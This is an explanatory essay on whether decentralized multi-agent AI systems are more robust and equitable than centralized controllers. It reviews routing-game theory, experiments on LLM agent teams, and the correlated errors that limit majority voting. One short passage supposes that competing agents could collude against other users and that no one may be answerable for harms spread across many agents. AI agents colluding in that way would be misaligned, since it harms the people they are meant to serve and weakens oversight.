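# Does a multi-agent ecosystem of AI systems give more robust and equitable outcomes than a centralized controller?

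## The claim and how to test it

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a huge body of text to produce new text. An LLM agent is an LLM that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web search or a program that runs code. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) describe these steps as a cycle in which the model reads the task history, chooses an action (such as a search for "pandas"), receives an observation (such as five matching files), adds both to the history and chooses again.

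A centralized controller is a single decision-maker that assigns work, routes or resources to all the agents sharing a task or market. A multi-agent ecosystem has no central controller, and the outcome depends on how many AI agents, often with different owners and goals, interact. Some researchers argue that the ecosystem is more robust, meaning that it keeps working when a part makes a mistake, fails, lies or is attacked. They also argue that it is more equitable, meaning that it divides gains and losses more fairly among the people affected. Some of them apply this argument to the whole AI industry, while other researchers would prefer a single project in charge.

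Robustness and equity need separate evidence. A market can survive every shock while most of the gains go to a few traders, and a ration office can treat everyone equally but be put out of operation by a single fire.

### Why many agents might do better

A system with one controller has a single point of failure, because when the controller goes wrong, everything that depends on it goes wrong too. *DynaHMRC* (2026), which presents a method for coordinating robots without a central planner, gives an example from a competing system that has one. The planner misjudged how far the task had progressed, and all the robots stood idle, which delayed the recovery of a missing object. The example shows how this failure works, but it is poor evidence of how often it happens because it comes from the developers of a rival method.

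Deliberate attack is a related worry. FEE's *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*, a republished essay by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, argues that an attacker can coerce one person with a single threat but needs ten simultaneous threats if ten people share control. It also argues that leaders of corporations and governments collude all the time to benefit themselves at the expense of customers, employees and citizens, who are less well organized, and that spreading control makes this harder.

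The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) made the argument from local knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, which asked whether one authority should plan an economy or many separate people should each plan their part. He observed that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as a half-idle machine, a surplus stock, or a cargo ship about to sail partly empty. Such facts change daily, and the statistics a central planner relies on leave them out, because compiling statistics means lumping together items that differ in location and quality. He concluded that decisions that depend on these facts must be left to the "man on the spot".

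Hayek saw that this solves only part of the problem, since the man on the spot does not know what is going on elsewhere. Prices give him the information he needs. If a source of tin dries up, the price of tin rises, and thousands of users economize on it without needing to learn why. Hayek also put limits on his argument that people tend to forget when they repeat it. It is an argument about change, because a detailed plan does much less harm when things go as expected. It does not cover scientific knowledge, which a group of well-chosen experts may hold best. The choice between the two systems depends on whether it is easier to bring scattered knowledge to the center or to give each local decision-maker the extra information needed to fit in with the rest.

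The same practical issue arises with LLM agents. *DynaHMRC* attributes part of the central planner's trouble to its reliance on a compressed picture of the whole task. But Kim and colleagues point out that any team of agents, with or without a controller, has to compress what it knows into messages and loses some information, whereas a single agent keeps the entire history in one place. Hayek's argument has less force against a controller that can take in the local facts than against one that cannot.

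Two more arguments are specific to agents. They can check one another's work, and a reviewer that did not write a program may notice a bug that its author missed. They may also be cheaper. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) predict that businesses will prefer cheap specialized models because a single top model costs too much for most tasks. General ability may then first appear, they argue, in a network of agents that pass each task to whichever of them does it best. Most of their paper is about what could go wrong in such a network.

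### Why they might do worse

Agents without a manager can disrupt each other's work. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave coding projects of twenty subtasks each to teams of one to five agents. In one version the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, and in the other the agents chose their own and discussed the work as they went. The self-organizing teams overwrote one another's files, redid finished work and started functions before the code they depended on existed. Their median number of failed tests was 19, against 4 for the teams with fixed assignments. The median self-organizing run was also slower than a single agent, at 0.88 times its speed, while the median run with fixed assignments was faster, at 1.36 times.

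Self-organization had one clear benefit. When an agent was slow, its teammates could pick up the unfinished tasks, and the typical wait for the slowest member fell from 2.64 seconds to 1.42. The teams with fixed assignments also had nobody in charge once the run began, so the experiment measures the value of a sensible division of labor. It does not test what happens when a live controller divides the labor badly.

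Agents that ought to compete can also collude against everyone else. Buterin calls this a paradox of decentralized systems, because the same ability to coordinate can serve good and bad ends. People praised the Ethereum community for agreeing on and releasing an emergency repair within six days. Blockchain operators who coordinate that well could also organize an attack on the other users.

Finally, nobody may be responsible for the whole system. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands". When many agents each contribute a little to a harm, it is hard to trace who should answer for it, and central oversight may be impossible. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, gives the "flash crash" of 2010 as a warning. The usual explanation of that sudden collapse in share prices is that automated trading programs reacted to one another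 faster than any human could step in, which could happen without any single program malfunctioning.

### From one controller to many centers

Several arrangements lie between a single controller and a set of uncoordinated agents, and they differ mostly in who may communicate with whom. The table follows the scheme of Kim and colleagues.

| Arrangement | Who communicates | Who settles the result | Channels between agents, with five workers |
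|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | No agent with any other | A program combines the outputs at the end | 0 |
| Orchestrator and workers | The orchestrator with each worker | The orchestrator | 5 |
| Decentralized coordination | Every agent with every other | The agents, by consensus | 10 |
| Hybrid | The orchestrator with each worker, and some workers with each other | The orchestrator, after the workers have conferred | More than 5 |

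In a team of agents, the orchestrator acts as the centralized controller. It splits up the task, assigns the parts, monitors progress and assembles the answer. Under decentralized coordination, the agents communicate as peers and none is in charge. The last column shows how many communication channels each arrangement needs. The number grows in proportion to the number of workers when everything goes through an orchestrator, and roughly with its square when everyone talks to everyone. An orchestrator with twenty workers needs 20 channels, while twenty peers need 190. Independent agents don't need these channels, but without them they cannot correct each other. In the version that Kim and colleagues tested, the final step only joins the outputs together, so one agent's mistake goes straight into the result.

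All of these are teams, with one owner and one goal. In an ecosystem, each agent may serve someone different. Tomašev and colleagues imagine two personal assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation on the same date for their users. The assistants bid, one gives way, and the other pays it. No party needs to see the whole system. Another possibility is polycentric governance, in which several centers of authority coexist, each with its own members, who can move between them.

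The two extremes may not be the interesting options. In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a system with a parameter that runs from 0 to 1. At 0, the whole request goes to a centrally managed team, and at 1, it goes to a team of peers. In between, a coordinator splits the request into pieces and sends each piece to one team or the other, with probabilities that depend on the parameter. The researchers tested fifteen values on sets of reasoning problems, keeping the model and the five agents the same. In five of six experimental settings, some intermediate value had a higher average accuracy than both extremes.

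That result may be luck, because each position had only two or three runs, and the best of thirteen noisy intermediate averages will often beat two endpoints by chance. The intermediate positions also all rely on the coordinator to divide the work and put the answer together, so they are still partly centralized. It is safer to conclude only that no single position won across all the subjects.

### What "decentralized" can mean

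People use "decentralized" to mean different things. Buterin distinguishes how many physical computers make up a system, how many people or organizations control those computers, and whether the system behaves like one object or like a swarm. A blockchain is decentralized in the first two respects and centralized in the third, since all its computers maintain a single agreed record. An ordinary company is centralized in all three.

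For AI agents, it is useful to distinguish who makes the decisions, who owns the agents, and which models they run. One of these can be centralized while another is not. A company might run a hundred copies of one model that settle everything among themselves, so decisions are decentralized but ownership and the model are fully centralized. Fifty rival shops might each own a pricing agent that runs on a model from the same developer. An orchestrator might direct agents from five different developers, so decisions are centralized but the models vary.

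The experiments with LLM teams mostly vary only who makes the decisions. Mieczkowski and colleagues built every team from copies of a single model, and Peng and colleagues used one model throughout. These results can help show whether peers coordinate as well as a manager does. They cannot settle whether a world with many AI developers would be safer than one with a single developer, although the word "decentralized" appears in both discussions.

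### Three kinds of robustness, three measures of equity

Containing an error means keeping one agent's mistake from spreading to the others. Kim and colleagues measure this by dividing a team's error rate by the error rate of a single agent on the same tasks. The ratio shows whether teamwork adds errors (above 1) or removes them (below 1).

Containing errors and surviving the loss of the controller are different properties. An orchestrator that checks every piece of work may contain errors very well, but the team may still stop if the orchestrator fails. Peer agents may keep working when any one of them drops out, even if they are bad at catching each other's mistakes.

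A multi-agent system can also suffer correlated failure, in which many agents make the same mistake at the same time because they share a model, data or circumstances. Adding more agents doesn't protect against this. Suppose five agents each get a certain kind of question wrong 10% of the time and the majority answer counts. The majority is wrong about 0.9% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time, as often as a single agent, if they all get the same questions wrong. Buterin gives the example of an aircraft with four jet engines, which is safer than an aircraft with one unless a rogue factory employee built a fault into all four. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues accept that this applies to their own proposal, whose layers of safeguards form a strong defense only if they tend to fail for different reasons.

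Equity also needs more than one measure. The surplus is the total gain from a trade or from cooperation, compared with not taking part. Suppose one arrangement yields a surplus of 10, split 5 and 5, and another yields 20, split 6 and 14. The first is fairer if we compare shares, but the second is fairer if we compare the worst-off participants, because 6 is more than 5. Now suppose a third arrangement yields 30, the highest total, but one participant gains 31 and the other loses 1. Measuring only the total would miss that loss, so a test also needs to compare each participant's outcome with not taking part.

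### Pigou's two roads

An example named after the economist Arthur Pigou shows how efficiency and equity can conflict. Two roads lead from one town to another. The fixed road always takes 1 hour. The crowded road takes *x* hours when a fraction *x* of the drivers use it, so it takes half an hour if half of them do.

Left to themselves, all the drivers take the crowded road, because it is quicker as long as anyone is on the fixed road. Everyone then takes 1 hour. A controller who minimizes the average time, *x* · *x* + (1 − *x*) · 1, puts half the drivers on each road (*x* = 1/2). Those on the crowded road then take half an hour, the others take an hour, and the average is 0.75 hours.

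The price of anarchy is the average travel time when all drivers choose their routes selfishly, divided by the lowest average a controller could achieve. Here it is 1 divided by 0.75, or 4/3. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) proved that it never exceeds 4/3 in a road network of any size, if each road's travel time is a constant plus an amount proportional to its traffic.

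Their proof starts with the selfish pattern, whose total delay is *C*, and halves the traffic on every road. With linear delays, the halved pattern is the best possible way to route half as many drivers. Its total delay is at least *C*/4, because half the drivers remain and each still faces at least half the original delay. The controller must then add the other half of the drivers. Each one adds at least as much to the total delay, including the delay inflicted on others, as each driver faced in the selfish pattern, so together they add at least *C*/2. No controller can therefore get the total below *C*/4 + *C*/2, or three quarters of *C*.

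The bound assumes that the amount of traffic is fixed, each driver is a negligible part of it, drivers take the quickest route, and only total travel time matters. If there are a few large players, each with one indivisible load of equal size, the worst case with linear delays rises to 2.5. Steeper delays have a larger effect. If the crowded road takes *x*¹⁰ hours, so that it runs freely until it is almost full and then jams, the price of anarchy in the two-road example is about 3.5, and it grows without limit as the curve gets steeper. But Roughgarden and Tardos found that, even with steep curves, selfish drivers never spend more time in total than a perfect controller would need to route twice as much traffic.

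The controller in this fraction is idealized. It knows the delay on every road, and every driver obeys it. Hayek objected that no real planner is in that position. The price of anarchy is therefore the most that central control could gain, and a real controller with stale or partial information will gain less, or may even do harm.

The controller's plan also leaves the drivers less equal. Under selfish routing everyone took an hour. Under the plan half of them still do, while the rest get home in half the time. How unfair that is depends on the measure, as Su, Alanqary and colleagues (2026), in *Average Unfairness in Routing Games*, show by comparing several. The slowest driver takes twice as long as the fastest, which is the worst ratio that an optimal plan can produce with linear delays. Yet no driver is slower than under selfish routing. All of the gain goes to one half of the drivers,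 and the other half lose nothing. (If the drivers took turns, each would average 45 minutes and the inequality would disappear over time, but then someone has to keep the rota.)

Small changes to the road network give very different results. Roughgarden's *How Unfair is Optimal Routing?* makes the fixed road slower, so that it takes, say, 1.9 hours. Selfish drivers still all use the crowded road and take 1 hour. The controller sends 5% of them to the slow road, which nearly doubles those drivers' travel time and lowers the average by 9 seconds.

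In Braess's paradox, by contrast, a central controller does better than drivers choosing for themselves. Two routes each combine a road that slows with traffic and a road that always takes 1 hour. A shortcut that takes no time joins the routes in the middle, so a driver can use both of the roads that slow with traffic and skip both 1-hour roads. Selfish drivers all do this, and each trip takes 2 hours. A controller who closes the shortcut and splits the traffic evenly cuts every trip to 1.5 hours.

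| Network | Selfish: every driver's time | Controller: average time | Controller: slowest driver ÷ fastest | Controller: slowest driver ÷ selfish time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigou's two roads | 1 hour | 0.75 hours | 2 | 1 |
| Two roads, fixed road takes 1.9 hours | 1 hour | 0.9975 hours | 2 | 1.9 |
| Braess's network | 2 hours | 1.5 hours | 1 | 0.75 |

The central plans for the first two networks are equally unfair when measured by the ratio of the slowest trip to the fastest. Compared with the selfish outcome, though, the first plan harms nobody, while the second makes a few drivers worse off for almost no gain. In Braess's network, central control is better on every measure. So even with perfect information and identical drivers, whether central control is fairer than letting drivers choose their own routes depends on the road network.

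Four questions make claims about real systems comparable in the same way:

1. What does the arrangement distribute? It may be decisions, ownership or models. Pigou's drivers have only the choice of route.
2. Compared with what? A perfect controller, an ordinary fallible one and no system at all are three different yardsticks, and a design can beat one and lose to another.
3. Robust to what? In the road examples nothing ever breaks, so they have no bearing on robustness, however good the controller's average looks.
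4. Fair to whom? The answer can change with the measure, and also with who counts: the drivers on the slow road, all the drivers, or the people who live beside it.

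## The same task under a manager and among peers

Researchers can test what a manager adds by giving the same models the same tasks and changing only which agents communicate with each other. Kim and colleagues at Google Research, Google DeepMind and MIT did this in a study whose expanded version covers 260 configurations, each combining one model, one arrangement and one set of tasks. The agents in such a team share one owner and one goal, so there are no gains to divide among competing parties, and none of these experiments measures equity.

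### Five arrangements and six sets of tasks

The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from small ones such as GPT-5 nano up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Prompts and tools stayed the same for the single agent and the four kinds of team, which ran as follows:

- A single agent takes at most 10 steps.
- Three independent agents work in parallel, with no vote on their outputs at the end.
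- An orchestrator has three workers, each of which takes up to three steps and reports back. The orchestrator checks the reports against one another, then either starts another round (there can be five) or writes the answer.
- Three peers debate for three rounds. In each round every agent takes up to three steps, shows the others its findings and challenges theirs.
- A hybrid team adds short phases of discussion among the workers to the orchestrator's rounds.

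Four of the task sets have 50 to 100 tasks each: questions for a junior financial analyst, web searches that combine facts from several sites, crafting objects in Minecraft, and routine office work with 16 software tools. The other two, repairing real software bugs and technical jobs on a computer's command line, have only 20 tasks each because they are expensive to run.

The table shows the single agent's average success rate and how much better or worse each kind of team did, as a percentage of that rate. For example, +80.8% in finance means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

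| Tasks | Single agent | Orchestrator | Peers | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| Command-line jobs | 34.4% | −19.2% | −6.5% | +1.7% |

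The kind of task mattered far more than whether there was a manager. Peers beat managed teams on four of the six task sets, by at most about five percentage points, and lost on the other two by less than that. The results for software repair and command-line jobs are also very noisy, since the margin of error for one model in one arrangement is around 20 points either way.

Whether the agents communicated made a bigger difference than whether they had a manager. Independent agents did worse than both orchestrated teams and peers on every set except the command-line jobs. Overall they succeeded 37.0% of the time, against 46.3% for orchestrated teams and 47.7% for peers. A single agent, at 46.6%, did about as well as either kind of team.

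### Why finance gained and crafting lost

Kim and colleagues looked for the reason in the agents' logs. One crafting task was to make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone. A single agent did this in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks of diorite onto the crafting grid and making the wall. An orchestrated team split the task among three workers. One researched the recipe, although looking it up is instant. Another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see. The third did the only necessary job, which was making the wall.

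The finance questions were easier to divide. A single agent searched for news about a merger, made a shallow search of company filings, and then spent its remaining turns following one lead after another. In the orchestrated team, one worker researched news and regulation, another the filings, and another the effects on the company's operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. But the independent agents gained 57% on these questions without any coordination, so most of the benefit seems to come from searching in parallel, and the rest from the orchestrator.

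Mieczkowski and colleagues use Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, to limit how much faster parallel work can make a job. If a fraction *p* of the job can run in parallel on *s* workers, the job goes at most 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. Five agents can speed up a job by a factor of at most 3.6 if 90% of it is parallel, but only 1.2 if 20% is. Their coding teams followed this pattern when the researchers assigned the work in advance. The teams gained the most speed on the most parallel jobs and almost none on jobs where each step needed the one before. The law applies to speed, not accuracy, but it helps explain why extra agents help so little on a three-step crafting task.

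Coordination also uses up resources. Kim and colleagues report holding the budget at about 4,800 reasoning tokens (pieces of words) per trial. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average and an orchestrated team took 27.7, so the single agent had about 670 tokens per turn and the team had about 170. The number of turns also grows faster than the number of agents, and ten agents would need about 157 turns according to the researchers' fitted curve.

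The budgets were probably not equal, though. The same study reports that single agents achieved about three times as much success per token as orchestrated teams. Since the two had nearly the same success rate, equal budgets would have made them about equal on this measure too. If the teams used more tokens, a tight budget cannot fully explain their poor results, and the overhead of coordination looks even larger.

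### Do better models need a team?

Teams helped weak agents more than strong ones. On software repair, GPT-5 nano's success rate rose from 5% alone to 35% with either an orchestrator or peers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 70% alone to 55% with an orchestrator and 45% with peers. Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, and they call this their most robust finding.

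Their statistics support a weaker claim. The result that passes their strictest tests is the effect of the single agent's score, which means only that teams tend to do well where a single agent does well. The term that would show a shrinking benefit from extra agents misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.105) once the analysis accounts for results from the same task set being related. The pattern may well be real, but six task sets are too few to establish it.

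The researchers also built a formula to predict how well each arrangement will do. It picked the best one for 87% of the configurations they had not used to fit it. They then tried it on the web-browsing tasks with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. For each model, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would do best. The best team either had an orchestrator or worked as peers, depending on the model. These teams scored between 48% and 50%, compared with 34% to 45% for single agents. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) argues that the formula also fails to separate the size of a task from the arrangement of the team.

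Kim and colleagues also combined strong and weak models from the same developer in teams that did web browsing tasks. Teams with a weak manager and strong workers scored higher than teams with a strong manager and weak workers for all three developers: 21% against 19% for OpenAI's models, 23% against 18% for Google's and 42% against 37% for Anthropic's. These differences are small and come from 100 tasks, but they don't support the idea that a strong manager can make up for weak workers.

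### What "17.2 times" means

The study's best-known number is about robustness. In a January 2026 summary on Google's research website, Kim and colleagues wrote that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, while an orchestrator limited this to 4.4 times. They described the measure as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. A single agent scores 1.0 on this scale, a hybrid team 5.1 and a team of peers 7.8. A reader could easily conclude that uncoordinated agents give 17 times as many wrong answers as a single agent.

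A 17.2-fold rise in the failure rate is impossible, because the single agents already failed 53.4% of the time and 17.2 times that is over 900%. Even if failures were rare, three agents could not multiply them by 17. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) puts the chance of failure at no more than *n* × *p* when each of *n* agents gets its part wrong with probability *p* and one wrong part spoils the result. With three agents that are each wrong 1% of the time, the chance of failure is 2.97%, just under three times the rate for one.

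The 17.2 comes from an analysis of the agents' logs. In the expanded version of the study, Kim and colleagues call it a "trace-level" factor and describe it as the extra computation caused by coordination failures. This description is also hard to reconcile with their other figures. Independent agents took only 58% more turns than a single agent, and their logs contained no coordination failures because the agents did not coordinate.

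The task-level factor, the ratio of a team's error rate to a single agent's, is much smaller. The researchers put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The overall success rates in the same study imply 1.18 for independent agents, 1.03 for the hybrid team, 1.01 for the orchestrated team and 0.98 for peers. So independent agents, which don't communicate, failed about 18% more often than a single agent, while the orchestrated team failed about as often as the peers or a single agent. The peers failed slightly less often than the orchestrated team, even though their trace-level factor is nearly double.

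Kim and colleagues also tested whether the trace-level factor helps to predict success. It had no significant effect by itself (p = 0.66) or in combination with the number of tools (p = 0.33). Its effect in combination with the single agent's score was significant (p = 0.022), but not after they corrected for testing many factors at once. The test is also weak because it uses one value of the factor for all runs of an arrangement, so it can hardly separate error amplification from everything else that distinguishes an orchestrated team from a group of peers.

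The study's counts of different kinds of mistakes are better evidence that orchestrators contain errors. In 24.1% of cases, independent agents lost track of a fact they had already established, compared with 11.2% for peers and 8.3% for agents with an orchestrator. The rates of contradiction were 16.8%, 11.5% and 9.1% respectively. Peers and orchestrators limited calculation errors equally well. The hybrid team made more calculation errors than a single agent, and its agents misunderstood one another or got in each other's way in 12.4% of cases, compared with 3.2% for peers and 1.8% for orchestrated teams. On this evidence, a manager catches more errors than peers do, and adding peer discussion to a managed team makes things worse.

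Fewer mistakes in the logs did not lead to more finished tasks, possibly because of how teams divide work. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* points out that when agents work on different parts of a task, one agent's correct work does not make up for another's mistake, because every part has to be right. If three workers each get their part wrong 10% of the time, the whole fails 27% of the time. The orchestrator has to catch about two thirds of their errors to get back to 10%. Each part may be easier than the whole task, in which case the orchestrator can catch a smaller share. This calculation does not address whether agents that answer the same question can correct one another, especially when some of them lie or all share a blind spot.

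### Moving from manager to peers by degrees

Peng and colleagues tested whether something between a managed team and a team of peers works better than either, which a comparison of fixed arrangements cannot show. They varied a parameter, *d*, from 0, where the managed team gets the whole request, to 1, where the peers do. Up to 0.5, the coordinator cuts the request into very small pieces and sends each one to the peers with probability 2*d*, so the peers get every piece at 0.5. Above 0.5, it cuts larger pieces, and the probability starts again from zero, as 2*d* − 1.

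The parameter therefore switches abruptly between manager and peers. The peers do all the work at 0.5 but almost none at 0.5001. This matters for the headline result that intermediate settings beat both ends in five cases out of six, because two of the winning settings aren't mixtures of managed and peer work. On exam questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro), agents whose earlier practice was on other problems did best at exactly 0.5, where no managed team was involved. On a set of problems about two investors (SMFR), the best setting was 0.0001, where the managed team did practically everything.

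The settings next to the ends and the middle allow a cleaner comparison because the pieces stay the same size and only who works on them changes. The table shows the average accuracy in percent for each of these settings.

| Problems | Managed, whole (*d* = 0) | Managed, small pieces (0.0001) | Peers, small pieces (0.5) | Managed, larger pieces (0.5001) | Peers, larger pieces (0.9999) | Peers, whole (1) |
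|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 21.7 | 75.0 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 88.7 | 95.3 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 61.9 | 60.0 | 58.1 | 65.9 | 58.1 | 48.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, practice on other problems | 66.2 | 82.4 | 85.6 | 84.1 | 83.9 | 84.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, practice on similar questions | 70.5 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 84.8 | 58.6 | 64.3 |
| Graduate-level questions (R-Bench-T) | 55.8 | 63.3 | 69.8 | 73.0 | 68.3 | 55.4 |
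| Two-investor problems (SMFR) | 24.3 | 41.1 | 34.4 | 36.5 | 29.5 | 4.2 |

Splitting the task often changed the result more than replacing the manager did. The managed team went from 21.7% to 75.0% on the reasoning puzzles when it received small pieces, and the peers went from 4.2% to 34.4% on the two-investor problems. Peng and colleagues suggest that splitting the task contributes to the success of the intermediate settings, but say they cannot isolate its effect because the coordinator also assembles the final answer at those settings and is absent at the two extremes.

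With small pieces, the peers did better than the managed team in three cases, worse in two and equally well in one. With larger pieces, the managed team did better in five of the six, although once by only 0.2 points. A manager may help more when the pieces are big enough to need planning of their own. But each figure averages only two or three runs, and some of the gap may come from the software, because the managed team and the peers ran on different programs with different limits. For example, the managed team could go through twelve rounds of planning, while the peers could carry out at most five pieces of work per task.

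### Swarms with a forum, and a chief executive

The teams in these studies are small, but Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes much larger groups. In one experiment, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual computer and the same instructions, and all could post on a shared forum. Nobody assigned the work, and the agents reviewed one another's findings, but a separate agent served as the central judge of whether each flaw was new and real.

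For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents that each searched a part of the code chosen in advance. When both groups used Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated agents found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21.

The difference is much smaller after adjusting for token use and for which code was searched. The coordinated group used 27 million tokens and the independent agents 6.5 million, so they found about 9.9 and 3.2 flaws per million tokens. The independent agents were also confined to the core code, while roughly half of the group's finds were outside it. In the core code alone, the group found about 5 flaws per million tokens, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on that basis. The group found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found.

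Coordination gave the group the freedom to search where flaws were easiest to find. Its agents also built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaws. The choice of model had a large effect as well. A group of Claude Opus 4.8 agents, organized in the same way, found 41 flaws.

Hunting for flaws suits this kind of group because one agent's failure to spot a bug doesn't damage another agent's work. Anthropic also gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for the web, a job with many dependencies. It told some groups only to form teams, and gave others a list of teams to form, such as programmers, artistic directors and play testers. In a third version, it named one agent as CEO and told the rest to take assignments from that agent.

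The choice of instructions made little difference. All the games were bad. They did not run at a speed that humans could play, and their interfaces were incomprehensible. The experiment is therefore a poor test of management, because it would be hard to detect a CEO's slight improvement to a terrible game. The CEO also had no way to enforce its authority. In the study by Kim and colleagues, workers could communicate only with the orchestrator, whereas Anthropic's agents could all still use the forum and change the shared code.

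The choice of model again mattered more than how the agents were organized. Agents propose changes to a shared program, and somebody then has to merge each change into the main version. In groups of 80, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few were merged, because the changes conflicted with one another and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files and hardly collaborated. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on the same files and got their changes merged.

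Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the best coding agents of the time lost nearly half their capability when two agents shared work that one could have done alone.

### Losing the manager

Kim and colleagues, Peng and colleagues, and Anthropic all left the manager running from start to finish. Their experiments can show whether a manager keeps errors from spreading, but they do not test the oldest argument against having one, which is that it is a single point of failure.

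In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made every agent miss steps at random and return later. AOrchestra, a system in which one agent delegates all the work and collects all the results, lost more than half of its score when agents missed a fifth of their steps. The researchers attribute this to the loss of the coordinator. A coordinator that has a 20% chance of missing each step has only an 11% chance of being present for ten steps in a row.

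Their own system, ScaleMAS, has no coordinator and no direct messages. Agents publish finished work to a shared store, cite the earlier work they built on, and search the store for anything useful. The search favors work that other agents have cited often. When an agent drops out, its published work stays in the store, and no other agent has to wait for it to return. Eight agents solved 49.0% of a set of mathematical proof problems when all were always present, and 22.0% when each was absent for four steps out of five. A single agent with the same rate of absence solved 2.0%.

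Removing the manager was not enough to make a system robust. Qi and colleagues also tested DeLM, in which agents have no coordinator and all read and write to a shared record. On a task of finding contradictions in software manuals, they added one agent that failed at every step. DeLM's score, which had never been above 7% on this task, fell below 1%. The researchers suspect that DeLM breaks down if the faulty agent takes part in dividing up the task. ScaleMAS never divides up the task, and its seven healthy agents scored 19.4% with or without a faulty eighth.

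These results come from ScaleMAS's own developers, who compared it with a coordinator that had no backup. A managed team that could replace a lost coordinator might do much better. ScaleMAS also has a central component, the shared store, which kept running throughout the dropout tests.

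## Whether agents correct one another's errors

Agents that work on separate parts of a task cannot outvote a mistake, but agents that all answer the same question can. Suppose five agents each answer correctly 80% of the time and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three of them are right is

0.8⁵ + 5 · 0.8⁴ · 0.2 + 10 · 0.8³ · 0.2² = 0.942

so the vote cuts the error rate from 20% to 5.8%. Now suppose that in 60% of cases the agents all give the same answer, perhaps because they learned from the same data, and that this shared answer is right 80% of the time. In the other 40% they answer independently, as before. The majority is then right 0.6 · 0.8 + 0.4 · 0.942 = 85.7% of the time. If they share an answer in every case, the figure is 80%.

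A huge panel of independent agents would almost never be wrong, but its accuracy could not exceed 88% if the agents shared an answer in 60% of cases. Independence can matter more than skill. Five independent agents that are each right 70% of the time reach 83.7% together, which beats five identical agents that are each right 80% of the time.

### How often models fail together

Real models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the Google researchers who compared teams) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with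 13% for random picks. Models from the same developer shared more mistakes, as did pairs of accurate models from different developers. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, but the trend with accuracy gives reason to doubt that better models will check each other better.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) converts this kind of overlap into an equivalent number of independent votes, *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*), where *k* is the number of voters and *φ* is the average correlation between two voters' errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both voters fail on exactly the same questions. In the example above it is 0.6, so the five agents are worth about 1.5 independent votes. Kohli's panel of nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does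 neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. With that correlation, no panel, however large, could be worth more than about 2.6.

The nine-model panel was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli estimated that nine independent voters with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

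Some of these shared "errors" may reflect a shared convention for reading the sentences. Kohli counted an answer as right if most of 100 human annotators gave it, and people disagreed moderately or a lot on two thirds of the questions. In about half of their unanimous mistakes, the models reported a contradiction where most people saw none, which may just be a stricter reading. But models also share errors on questions with an official answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

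In both studies, a majority vote did no better, or hardly better, than the best single model:

| Task | Number of models | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (first set) | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| The same task (second set) | 9 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Which of two explanations is more plausible? | 9 | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% |

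The comparison slightly favors the single model, because the researchers knew which model was best only after marking the answers. A typical member of Kohli's panel was right 67.5% of the time on the first set, so the vote was more accurate than a model chosen at random. For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of the fifteen models was right, but voting can't identify which one.

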